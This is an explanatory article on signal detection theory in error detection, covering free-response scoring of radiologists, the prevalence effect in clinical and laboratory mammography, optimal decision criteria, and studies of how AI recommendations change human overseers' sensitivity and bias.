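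A third reader shows why the weights matter. This reader marks the clean images in the same way, finds all three lesions in the second faulty image with ratings of 90, 70 and 60, and misses the lesion in the first. Without weights, this reader and D each score 6.5 out of 8 comparisons, or 0.81. With weights, D scores 0.875 and the third reader scores 0.625, because D found at least one lesion in each patient while the third reader missed one patient's only lesion.

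### Nine radiologists and 370 artificial nodules

The readers in a real study can differ just as widely. Schultheiss, Schmette and colleagues (2021), in *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, inserted artificial tumours into CT scans of healthy lungs and turned the scans into 201 chest radiographs. The researchers therefore knew the exact position of all 370 nodules. Nine radiologists, whose experience ranged from one month to at least three years, had 20 seconds for each radiograph. A mark counted as correct if it was within 30 pixels of a nodule. Four of the nine show how the scoring works:

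| | Nodules found | False marks | False marks per radiograph | Weighted AFROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 2 | 278 (75%) | 15 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Reader 4 | 185 (50%) | 9 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Reader 6 | 294 (79%) | 35 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Reader 8 | 281 (76%) | 276 | 1.37 | 0.54 |

Reader 8 found slightly more nodules than Reader 2, but about half of Reader 8's marks were on harmless places, compared with about one in 20 of Reader 2's. Reader 4 found far fewer nodules than Reader 8 and still scored much higher.

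Reader 8 scored 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 for marking nothing, which seems harsh for someone who found three-quarters of the nodules. The score is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.63. Only 20 of the 201 radiographs had no nodule, and the weighted AFROC doesn't count false marks on the other 181, so Reader 8's score depends on how confidently they marked those 20.

### Mammographers, residents and doctors reading chest radiographs

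Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms (2007), in *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free-response studies*, compared how experienced mammographers and two groups of residents (doctors in specialist training) marked lesions on mammograms. One group of residents was in its first period of mammography training and the other in its second. Each group had three people.

The researchers did not rely on an acceptance radius. Instead, they estimated how many marks came from seeing a lesion and how many from seeing something harmless. Marks that come from seeing a lesion should cluster tightly around its centre, while the rest should scatter widely. They fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, one narrow and one wide, to the distances between marks and lesions. The fit gave Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms these estimates:

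| Group | Marks | From seeing a lesion | From seeing something harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographers | 113 | 60 | 53 |
| Residents, second period | 104 | 42 | 62 |
| Residents, first period | 73 | 32 | 41 |

The mammographers found more lesions than the second-period residents and made fewer false marks, which points to greater sensitivity. The second-period residents found more lesions than the first-period residents but also made more false marks. Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms judged that the two groups of residents performed equally well, so the extra training seems to have made people readier to mark without making them better at telling lesions from normal tissue. New fingerprint trainees also differed from untrained people only in their criterion, though in the opposite direction.

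These results come from nine people. None of the differences between the groups in the fitted model was statistically significant, and the model fitted the least experienced group poorly. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

A larger study used the weighted AFROC. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software*, asked 12 doctors in Japan to read 200 chest radiographs, 60 of which showed a nodule, a larger mass or an area of consolidation (lung tissue that has filled up and looks white). The doctors marked the centre of each abnormality and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. They did this first on their own and then again with detection software, whose manufacturer supported the study. These are the results from the first reading:

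| Group | Weighted AFROC |
|---|---|
| Six doctors with less than 6 years' experience | 0.680 |
| Six doctors with 6 years or more | 0.811 |
| Junior residents | 0.61 |
| Physicians outside lung medicine | 0.746 |
| Radiologists | 0.806 |
| Lung specialists | 0.817 |

The more experienced doctors found 78% of the abnormalities and the others 66%. Toda and colleagues do not give false marks for the two groups, but the weighted AFROC makes it unlikely that the experienced doctors simply marked more freely. If doctors left more than half of the clean radiographs unmarked, a missed lesion would score at least 0.25 and a found lesion at most 1. Finding the extra lesions would then raise the figure of merit by about 0.09 at most, but the actual gap was 0.13. The experienced doctors probably also marked clean radiographs less often or less confidently, or gave real lesions higher ratings.

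The experienced doctors' lead was widest on lesions that the researchers classed as subtle, the middle of five difficulty levels. They found 59% of these, and the less experienced doctors found 30%. On the most obvious lesions, the figures were 89% and 80%. With the software, the less experienced doctors improved more, and the gap between the groups fell to 0.06.

The study has only six doctors in each group, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap slightly. The significance tests compare reading with and without the software, not experienced doctors with inexperienced ones. Experience is also confounded with specialty, because the junior residents were new to medicine and not yet specialists. Three doctors per specialty are too few to separate the two effects.

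### Finding a lesion and recognizing it

A radiologist can miss a lesion by never noticing it, or by noticing it and deciding that it is harmless. In *The radiological search model*, Chakraborty turns this distinction into a statistical model, building on Nodine and Kundel's account of how radiologists look at images. The radiologist first glances at the whole image, and some places stand out. They then examine each of those places and decide whether to report it.

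The model describes a reader with four numbers:

- λ′ is the average number of harmless places per image that stand out.
- ν′ is the probability that a lesion stands out.
- μ is the distance between the average felt suspicion of lesions and of harmless places, once they have stood out. It works like d′.
- ζ is the criterion for reporting a place.

The first two numbers describe search, and μ describes judgement. For a given criterion, the model predicts:

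Lesion localization fraction = ν′ × Φ(μ − ζ)

False marks per case = λ′ × Φ(−ζ)

Two hypothetical readers can get the same results for opposite reasons. Both notice an average of 1.5 harmless places per image and use a criterion of 1. The first notices 90% of lesions but judges them poorly (μ = 1), while the second notices only 50% but judges them well (μ = 2.28). Both mark 45% of the lesions and average 0.24 false marks per image.

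If both readers relax their criterion to 0, each makes 0.75 false marks per case, and the first reports 76% of the lesions while the second reports 49%. The second reader can never exceed 50%, however readily they mark, because the other half of the lesions never stood out to them. Both FROC curves end at 1.5 false marks per case, with the first reader reporting 90% of the lesions and the second 50%.

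The two readers need different training. The first needs to practise telling lesions from look-alikes, and the second needs to learn where to look. Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms suggest in *Inverse dependence of search and classification performances in lesion localization tasks* that radiologists may learn to make up for poor search with better judgement. They note that efforts to improve performance focus almost entirely on judgement, and think that improving search might achieve more. The idea that radiologists learn to compensate is reasonable, but a relationship between two estimated abilities cannot show that they do. A training experiment would test the idea directly.

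In Toda and colleagues' study, less experienced doctors missed 70% of the subtle lesions, but the marks alone don't show whether they failed to notice the lesions or noticed and dismissed them. Recording eye movements could help, since a doctor whose gaze never rested on a lesion probably didn't consider it.

### Objections to free-response scoring

In *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies*, Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013) call the choice of radius subjective and say that researchers have little guidance. They had 21 radiologists read 80 chest radiographs, half of them with nodules, and scored the marks with several radii to suggest guidelines.

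A larger radius counts some false marks as correct and makes every reader look better. In the study of mammographers and residents, accepting any mark within one degree of visual angle would have credited the mammographers with 71 lesions, compared with the 60 that the model estimated. A small radius penalizes people who see a lesion but mark it inaccurately. The least experienced residents' marks were somewhat more scattered around the lesions than the other groups', although the difference was not significant. If novices generally mark lesions less accurately, a small radius will exaggerate the experts' lead.

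The method that Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms used doesn't need a radius, but it estimates only how many marks came from seeing a lesion, not which ones. Researchers must classify each mark to calculate a weighted AFROC, so they still need a radius for that. The simplest safeguard is to fix the radius before the study and report whether a larger or smaller one changes the conclusions.

Other critics object to the figure of merit itself. Chakraborty writes that reviewers have held up papers by users of his software because the meaning of the AFROC was "not intuitively clear". He replies that nobody can test a claim about what is intuitively clear, and that the area under the curve has a plain meaning as a probability. He is right about the second point, but this probability does not show how many patients would need further tests, which a hospital wants to know, and two readers with the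 same figure may make very different numbers of false marks. Researchers can meet this objection by reporting the weighted AFROC together with the lesion localization fraction and false marks per case at the rating where readers would act.

Statistical models of free-response data face a further difficulty, which is whether a reader's marks are independent of one another. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, published a new method in December 2025 that depends on this assumption. They wanted to fix three weaknesses in existing practice:

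- Straight lines between the observed points underestimate the area, as they do for ROC curves.
- Researchers usually get confidence intervals by resampling the data, which may lack a theoretical justification for these areas.
- No existing method gives a confidence interval for the share of lesions that a reader finds at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Sun and colleagues use a model with two stages, like the search model. Each lesion has a fixed probability of getting a mark, and the number of false marks on a clean image follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The ratings come from smooth distributions, such as normal curves. Sun and colleagues find the values that make the observed data most likely and derive how much the estimates would vary from study to study. The derivation is harder than usual because the number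 of ratings also varies by chance, since a reader who makes fewer marks supplies fewer ratings. A single fitted model gives a smooth curve and intervals for the area under it and for the share of lesions found at any chosen false-alarm rate.

In 2009, Bandos and colleagues criticized such independence assumptions as hard to justify. Sun and colleagues reply that they are analysing software, and that an algorithm's result for one place is unlikely to affect its result for another. They also report that the method still performed well in simulations with mild dependence.

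That reply does not apply easily to people. After finding one cancer, a radiologist may search less carefully for a second, or may start to suspect everything else in the image. For human readers, the jackknife is the safer choice because it leaves out a whole image at a time, so it does not assume that the marks within an image are independent.

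## The same readers when abnormal cases are common and when they are rare

Researchers test radiologists on a far higher share of abnormal images than radiologists see at work. In the study that added artificial nodules to chest radiographs, nine in ten radiographs contained at least one nodule, and 15% of the Spanish mammograms came from women with cancer. In a screening programme the share is about 0.3%. When the share of faulty items, or prevalence, is low, people tend to miss a larger fraction of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

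### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had untrained people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The observers' false-alarm rate was 0.03%, which is too low to show whether they had become more cautious or less able. Suppose 0.03% was the rate when tools were common. If d′ stayed the same while misses rose from 7% to 30% as tools became rare, false alarms would have fallen to about six in a million. Laboratory experiments don't show observers enough pictures to measure a rate that low.

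Later experiments have found more than one cause of the effect. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin lesions, it is largely but not entirely a shift towards a stricter criterion. When targets are rare, people also give up the search sooner if they haven't found one. Someone who stops early may never look at the target, which reduces sensitivity.

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that the screeners also missed rare targets.

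### The same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect occurs among experts at work by adding 100 test mammograms to the ordinary screening work of an American hospital. Fifty came from women with cancer and 50 from women who stayed free of it for at least two years. The cases were spread over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case was read by one of 14 radiologists, who learned that it was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

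| | Cancers missed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

(The values of d′ and c come from putting the average rates into the formulas.)

The difference in misses was statistically significant and the difference in false alarms was not. Both d′ and c changed, but the evidence is stronger for the change in c. In a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent, the shift in c is about three times its standard error, and the drop in d′ is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The radiologists were probably more reluctant to flag cases in the clinic, and they may also have been less sensitive there. If only the criterion had changed, they should have flagged about 10% of the clean cases in the clinic, or five of 50, but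 they flagged ten.

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. Each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, but this is weak evidence that the cancers were easy to see. If each reader had a 50% chance of spotting a given cancer, at least one of the six would spot it 98% of the time. However, seven of the 15 were found by all six readers, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

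The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, a false alarm could not lead to a biopsy, and a miss could not leave a cancer untreated. Evans and colleagues admit that the ideal experiment is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. A laboratory session with 50 cancers at a realistic prevalence of 1% would need 5,000 mammograms, which would take each reader 150 hours at the study's pace in the laboratory.

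They doubt that motivation explains the result, since people ought to try harder with patients they believe are real. That seems right, but wanting to avoid needless recalls is also a motive, and it would be stronger in the clinic.

### How the AUC can stay the same while the criterion moves

Laboratory studies of radiologists seemed at first to contradict the prevalence effect. In 2003, Gur, Rockette and colleagues reported an experiment in which 14 readers looked for lung nodules, interstitial disease and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at five levels of prevalence, from 28% down to 2%. The AUC did not change significantly.

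If a reader adds five points to every rating and the cut-off stays the same, the reader flags more images, both faulty and clean. The images stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Signal detection theory therefore predicts a constant AUC when only the criterion moves.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, went back to the 2003 data to see whether the ratings had shifted. They had. These are the averages over all the readers at the highest and lowest prevalence:

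| Abnormality | Prevalence | Rating of clean images | Rating of faulty images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 28% | 17.4 | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| | 3% | 21.1 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
| Nodule | 21% | 15.4 | 52.6 | 37.2 |
| | 2% | 20.1 | 57.6 | 37.5 |
| Pneumothorax | 21% | 4.7 | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| | 2% | 6.0 | 61.7 | 55.7 |

The gap between the ratings of faulty and clean images hardly changed, which fits the stable AUC. But the ratings rose as the disease became rarer, and Gur and colleagues note that one would intuitively expect the opposite. Evans and colleagues cite this change as consistent with a criterion shift. The ratings did shift, but if readers had flagged every image above a fixed rating, they would have flagged more images when disease was rare, whereas the mammographers in the clinic seem to have flagged fewer.

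However, ratings alone can't show whether readers have become readier to send patients for more tests. Readers may adjust how they use the scale to suit the images in front of them, and so give a slightly odd radiograph a higher rating when it appears among hundreds of normal ones.

An experiment outside medicine shows the expected pattern more clearly. In *You shall not pass*, participants checked identity documents for faces that did not match, and rated each on a six-point scale. They were more likely to accept mismatches when mismatches were rare, but ROC analysis showed that prevalence shifted their criterion and had a much smaller effect on how well they could tell matches from mismatches.

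### Where the findings still conflict

Some experiments keep the images the same and change only what the radiologists expect. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest radiographs, half of them abnormal, but varied what they were told about how many were abnormal. Those who expected more abnormal images looked for longer but were no more accurate.

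A later study, *Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?*, also found longer scrutiny. In one of its three groups, ratings of clean images rose with expected prevalence (P = .038), the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest radiographs with clinical histories that changed how likely an abnormality seemed, and higher expectations led them to report abnormalities too readily. Telling readers what to expect may affect them differently from showing them hundreds of clean images in a row, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

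Experts may also respond to prevalence differently from novices. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had radiologists and novices search for three kinds of lesion, whose prevalence varied from 2% to 40%. The novices missed all three kinds equally often. The radiologists missed the most common kind more often than the others, which is the opposite of the usual effect.

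Researchers also disagree about whether radiologists perform better at work or in a test. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists did better in the clinic (P = .035) and differed less from one another there. This seems hard to reconcile with Evans's study, in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic. One possible reason is that the radiologists in the 2008 study had help from detection software in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

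Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tried to keep such conditions equal. Ten Australian readers each reread, in the clinic or in a laboratory, 200 mammograms they had reported in earlier years. Their scores tended to be higher in the tests than in the original reports, apparently because they caught more cancers, although the difference in hit rates was not significant. Soh and colleagues considered whether Australian targets for low recall rates had led readers to use a stricter criterion at work. That should have meant more false alarms in the tests, which they didn't find.

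Another possible explanation is the makeup of the sets. About half of the cancers in each set were ones the reader had originally missed, so the clinical hit rate was about 50% by design. A reader might catch 75% of cancers in ordinary work and, on a second look, find 90% of those caught the first time and 30% of those missed. On a set with equal numbers of both, this reader would find 60%. The hit rate would appear to rise by ten points even though neither the reader nor the conditions had changed.

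Readers who do well in a test do not always do well at work. Rutter and Taplin gave 27 American radiologists a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and compared the results with the same radiologists' clinical records. Miglioretti and colleagues report a moderate correlation (0.41) between the share of clean mammograms that a radiologist accepted in the test and the share accepted in the clinic, but no evidence of a correlation between hit rates in the two settings (−0.18). The hit rates may have been too noisy to correlate, because the test included only 30 cancers and each radiologist's clinical record included few.

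### The best criterion for a given prevalence

Evans and colleagues think that caution about rare events is usually wise, though perhaps not in medical screening. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate exactly how much caution is wise, given the prevalence and the harm done by each kind of mistake.

Let p be the prevalence, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Before the reviewer looks at an item, the odds that it is faulty are p/(1 − p). The feeling of wrongness that the item produces multiplies these odds by the height of the faulty curve at that point divided by the height of the clean curve. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the resulting odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this means that the reviewer should flag whenever the ratio of the heights is greater than

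β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

This is the same β that many older studies report as a measure of bias, but here it is the best value rather than the one a person uses. To turn it into a value of c, measure felt wrongness, x, from the neutral point. The clean curve then has its mean at −d′/2 and the faulty curve at +d′/2. When both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of their heights is

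exp[−½(x − d′/2)²] / exp[−½(x + d′/2)²] = exp(d′x)

At the criterion, x equals c, so

ln β = c × d′, or c = ln β / d′

Reviewers A and B both have a d′ of 1.095. If 5% of the items are faulty and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, β is 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, its natural logarithm is 0.642, and the best c is 0.642/1.095 = 0.59. With that criterion, each reviewer would catch about 48% of the faulty items and flag about 13% of the clean ones.

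A reviewer who misses more than half of the errors sounds negligent. But here is what each policy would cost over 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, with a false alarm costing one unit and a miss ten:

| Policy | Errors caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50 | 950 | 950 |
| Accept everything unread | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewer A (c = −0.29) | 40 | 380 | 480 |
| Reviewer B (c = +0.29) | 30 | 190 | 390 |
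| Best criterion (c = +0.59) | 24 | 122 | about 380 |

Reviewer A catches the most errors of anyone who reads the items, but does barely better overall than someone who doesn't read them. Reviewer B does almost as well as possible with a criterion well short of the best one, so a reviewer doesn't need exact estimates of how common errors are or how bad each kind of mistake is.

The best criterion also depends on d′. With the same prevalence and costs, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 would catch only 15% of the errors at the best criterion, and one with a d′ of 2.5 would catch 84%. The weaker reviewer's evidence is rarely strong enough to justify a flag when so few items are faulty.

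People adjust their criterion much less than the formula recommends. Lowering prevalence from 50% to 1% multiplies the optimal β by 99, which at the mammographers' sensitivity should have moved c by nearly 3, but it moved by only 0.44. In the clinic they behaved as though a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a needless recall, and in the laboratory as though it were less than twice as bad. Their values are unlikely to have changed that much. More probably, they kept close to one habitual criterion and moved it a little.

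The figure of 80 is rough because it rests on 50 cancers and assumes equal curves. Anyone who thinks the clinical criterion was too strict, so that the radiologists flagged too few women, must argue that missing a cancer is worse than about 80 needless recalls. If it is less bad than that, the radiologists flagged too many women, even though they missed 30% of the cancers.

### What follows for studies that seed errors into half their items

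Experimenters often put errors into half of the items because this gives the most information about hits and false alarms for a given amount of reading, but it also changes the best criterion. If half of the items are faulty and a miss is still ten times as bad as a false alarm, Reviewer A's best c is −2.10. At that criterion, A would catch 99.6% of the errors and flag 94% of the clean items. Few participants would go that far, but a careful person who notices that half of the documents contain mistakes has good reason to flag more freely than at work.

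The hit rate from such a study is therefore a poor predictor of the hit rate at work. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are probably too high. The AUC and d′ should carry over better, but they may still be somewhat too high if people search less thoroughly when errors are rare. The drop in d′ in the clinic is weak evidence that they do.

Comparisons between experts and novices can also mislead, because experts may have set their criterion over years of work in which errors were rare, while novices can base theirs only on the test. In that case, the experts will catch fewer of the seeded errors even if both groups have the same d′. Telling everyone the proportion of faulty items may reduce the difference, as it did for the police investigators who judged confessions.

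Some researchers have suggested adding fake targets to ordinary work to raise prevalence and keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this in a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in the second experiment their false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. The fake targets had made people more willing to flag cases, which an instruction might have done more simply.

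A burst of practice with many targets and full feedback before a stretch of work with few targets looks more promising. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review, reports that most of the remedies its researchers tried in the laboratory failed, but this one seemed to help, and some evidence from airports supports it. Radiologists had not yet tried it at the time of the review.

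To learn what criterion people use at work, a researcher has to measure it there. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases into the normal workflow as a check on quality. This method keeps prevalence low and the consequences of errors real, but it is slow. Nine months of insertions gave each radiologist only seven or eight test cases, which is enough to assess the department as a whole but not each radiologist.

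## People deciding with AI recommendations: equal accuracy, different criteria

The reviewers in the earlier cases saw only the evidence, such as a mammogram or a pair of prints. Someone who decides with the help of an AI system also sees the system's answer and has to judge whether to accept it. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk uses.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as a signal detection task. Oversight reduces risk only if people reliably notice when the system is wrong. A wrong output is the faulty item, and reporting it is the flag.

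Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, so researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, because a larger share of the men hold a required licence. An overseer who flags this shortlist scores a hit if fairness means equal shortlisting rates, but a false alarm if it means treating equally qualified people alike.

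They sort the influences on sensitivity and bias into task, system and person factors. In the earlier cases, the prevalence of cancer was a task factor and a fingerprint examiner's years of practice were a person factor. Experiments on AI advice mostly vary the system, particularly how it presents its advice.

### Five ways of presenting the same advice

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK a series of word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and the participant decided whether a particular theme was present. Some of the words were red herrings that suggested a theme that wasn't there. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's advice came from answers GPT-4 produced beforehand, which the researchers adjusted so that 70% were right.

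Benk and Miller randomly assigned each person to one of five interfaces. A hit meant recognizing a theme that was present, and a false alarm meant accepting one that wasn't.

| Interface | What the participant got from the AI | Criterion (c) compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | |
| Recommendation | A yes-or-no answer | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | The answer, reasons and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
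| Recommendation and exploration | The answer and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence to explore, with no answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the interfaces. But all three groups that saw a recommendation had a lower criterion than the group without AI, so they needed less evidence to answer "theme". People who got a plain recommendation decided in 29 seconds on average, compared with 49 for the hypothesis-driven interface.

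Benk and Miller conclude that the hypothesis-driven interface preserves people's own standard of evidence and that recommendations do not. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was only 0.10 higher than that of the group with a plain recommendation, and the standard error of that difference is probably about 0.06, as it was for the comparisons with the control group. One interface differed significantly from the control group and the other didn't, but this does not establish that they differ from each other.

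### Whether a lower criterion is a bias

Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a "hidden bias", but it may have brought people closer to neutral. The baseline criterion in their model is 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say "theme". This is only a rough guide to the typical person without AI, because the model also adjusts for factors such as age. If it is about right, even the group with explanations had a criterion of about 0.82, still well above neutral. With a d′ of 1 and equal numbers of puzzles with and without a theme, moving from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise accuracy from 60% to 64%.

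*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person advised by a system does best with two criteria, a lower one when the system reports a signal and a higher one when it doesn't. The formula from the previous section, c = ln β / d′, gives their values. Suppose half the puzzles have a theme, the AI is right 70% of the time on both kinds, and the person has a d′ of 1 without help. Advice of "theme" multiplies the odds of a theme by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the best c is −0.85. After advice of "no theme", it is +0.85.

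Someone who follows this strategy has an overall hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Their d′ rises from 1 to 1.33, and their c stays at zero. Good use of evenly balanced advice therefore looks like a gain in sensitivity. Benk and Miller instead found a change in c and no difference in d′, so their participants probably gained little from the advice. However, they report only the AI's overall accuracy. If most of its mistakes were reports of themes that weren't there, people who followed it would have said "theme" more often for that reason alone.

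### What counts as the signal

In this experiment the signal was a theme in the words, whereas for Langer and colleagues it is a mistake by the AI. A d′ for themes doesn't measure how well people catch the AI's mistakes, although both studies use the same terms and Benk and Miller present their results as evidence about oversight.

Researchers can recode the same answers with the AI's mistakes as the signal. Giving the opposite answer to the AI's then counts as a flag. This is how an answer of "theme" scores under each coding:

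| Theme present? | AI's advice | Scored for detecting themes | Scored for detecting AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Theme" (right) | Hit | Correct acceptance |
| Yes | "No theme" (wrong) | Hit | Hit |
| No | "Theme" (wrong) | False alarm | Miss |
| No | "No theme" (right) | False alarm | False alarm |

The two codings can rank people very differently. Suppose three people each do 200 puzzles, half of them with a theme, and get recommendations from an AI that is right on 70% of each kind. The first person copies every recommendation. The second ignores the AI and is right on 70% of each kind. The third accepts every "theme" recommendation but, when the AI recommends "no theme", works out the answer alone with the same 70% accuracy.

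| | Correct | Hit and false-alarm rates for themes | d′ and c for themes | Hit and false-alarm rates for AI errors | d′ and c for AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 70% | 70%, 30% | 1.05, 0 | 0%, 0% | No ability shown, never flags |
| Ignores the AI | 70% | 70%, 30% | 1.05, 0 | 70%, 30% | 1.05, 0 |
| Checks only "no theme" | 70% | 91%, 51% | 1.32, −0.68 | 35%, 15% | 0.65, +0.71 |

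All three people are equally accurate. The first two have the same d′ and c for themes, yet one catches 42 of the AI's 60 mistakes and the other catches none. The third has the highest d′ for themes but misses two-thirds of the AI's mistakes. The third person's c also changes sign when calculated for the AI's mistakes instead of themes, because this person readily says "theme" but is reluctant to contradict the AI.

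When real data are recoded, the log-linear correction can make d′ misleading because the numbers of wrong and right recommendations usually differ. With 60 wrong and 140 right, the person who copies everything would get a d′ of 0.29 for detecting AI errors, despite never flagging one.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a third coding, in which following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. This reverses the AI-error coding, so the same set of answers gives the same d′ and a c with the opposite sign. But the paper counts only cases where the person's own answer disagreed with the AI's, because following advice you already agreed with shows little about how you treat advice.

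Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets with about 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. On average, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to follow either. When a study gave advice to one group but not another, Berger and colleagues had to estimate switching by comparing the groups.

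Explanations of the AI's reasoning produced no clear pattern in either measure. Berger and colleagues had a person and the AI judge each case separately, without showing the person the AI's advice, and a second person decided when they disagreed. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice, though between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person.

### The claim about experts

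Benk and Miller write in their abstract that experts are just as susceptible to the shift in criterion as novices, because task knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. But they later describe their participants as lay people, so their "experts" were lay people who knew more about the task. They had not spent years making consequential decisions, as radiologists and fingerprint examiners have, and that kind of practice may be what changes a criterion.

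The result also doesn't test whether experts are equally susceptible to recommendations. To show that, researchers would need to find that recommendations shift the criterion equally far in people with more and less knowledge. Suppose that knowledgeable people have a c of 1.0 with or without a recommendation, and that the others go from 1.2 without one to 0.8 with one. Both groups average 1.0, so knowledge would not predict the criterion, but only the less knowledgeable group would be susceptible.

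Ten puzzles per phase also give only a very rough estimate of each person's criterion. If five of the ten had a theme, changing one answer would move a person's c by at least 0.21 after the log-linear correction, while the plain recommendation moved the average c by 0.19. Averaging over nearly 60 people per interface makes a shift of that size detectable, but comparing the shift between more and less knowledgeable people within each interface would take many more people.

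This noise does not explain the contrast between d′ and c. When both are calculated from the same answers, the standard error of c is half that of d′, so an effect of knowledge on c half as large as its effect on d′ would have been about as easy to detect. Among lay people, knowing more about the puzzles therefore probably affected ability more than caution.

Berger and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on this question. In five of their studies, people had judged the same cases with and without advice, so the researchers could divide them into thirds by their accuracy without it. They found no systematic differences between high and low performers in how they used advice. Two of these studies used dermatologists, and another used doctors who perform colonoscopies. However, comparing high and low performers within a group is not the same as comparing experts with novices.

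### Telling people to be sceptical of the advice

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether a warning helps people reject bad advice. The 131 participants in Germany sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had made up. Some sorted geometric shapes according to rules they had to work out, and others separated photographs from AI-generated pictures. The advice's accuracy was about 90% at first, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the middle of the session, and then returned to 90%.

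All participants learned that the AI was good but could make mistakes. Half also read that they should remain cautious and that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors.

Peters and Scharlau calculated d′ for the images, so their signal was also the state of the world. Advice raised it from 0.95 to 1.83. The improvement was slightly smaller for people told to be cautious (0.85) than for the others (0.89). They also report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, which makes it possible to recode the answers with the AI's mistakes as the signal:

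| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected (hit rate) | Right advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | +0.45 |
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | +0.49 |

(The values of d′ and c come from pooling everyone's answers in each group.)

With the warning, people rejected slightly more advice of both kinds. Their criterion shifted in the expected direction, but too little to matter.

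A stronger warning might have done harm, because participants were already contradicting the AI too readily and a warning encourages them to do it more. Over the whole session, 79.7% of the advice was right and participants were right 79.3% of the time, so they would have done just as well by copying it. If rejecting good advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice, the best criterion c for people with this sensitivity is about +1.16, which would have made them right about 82% of the time.

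When a wrong answer from the AI could injure a patient, a lower criterion may still be justified even if people reject more good advice. The AI's mistakes in this study were also spread randomly across the images, whereas a real system may make most of its mistakes on cases that people find hard too.

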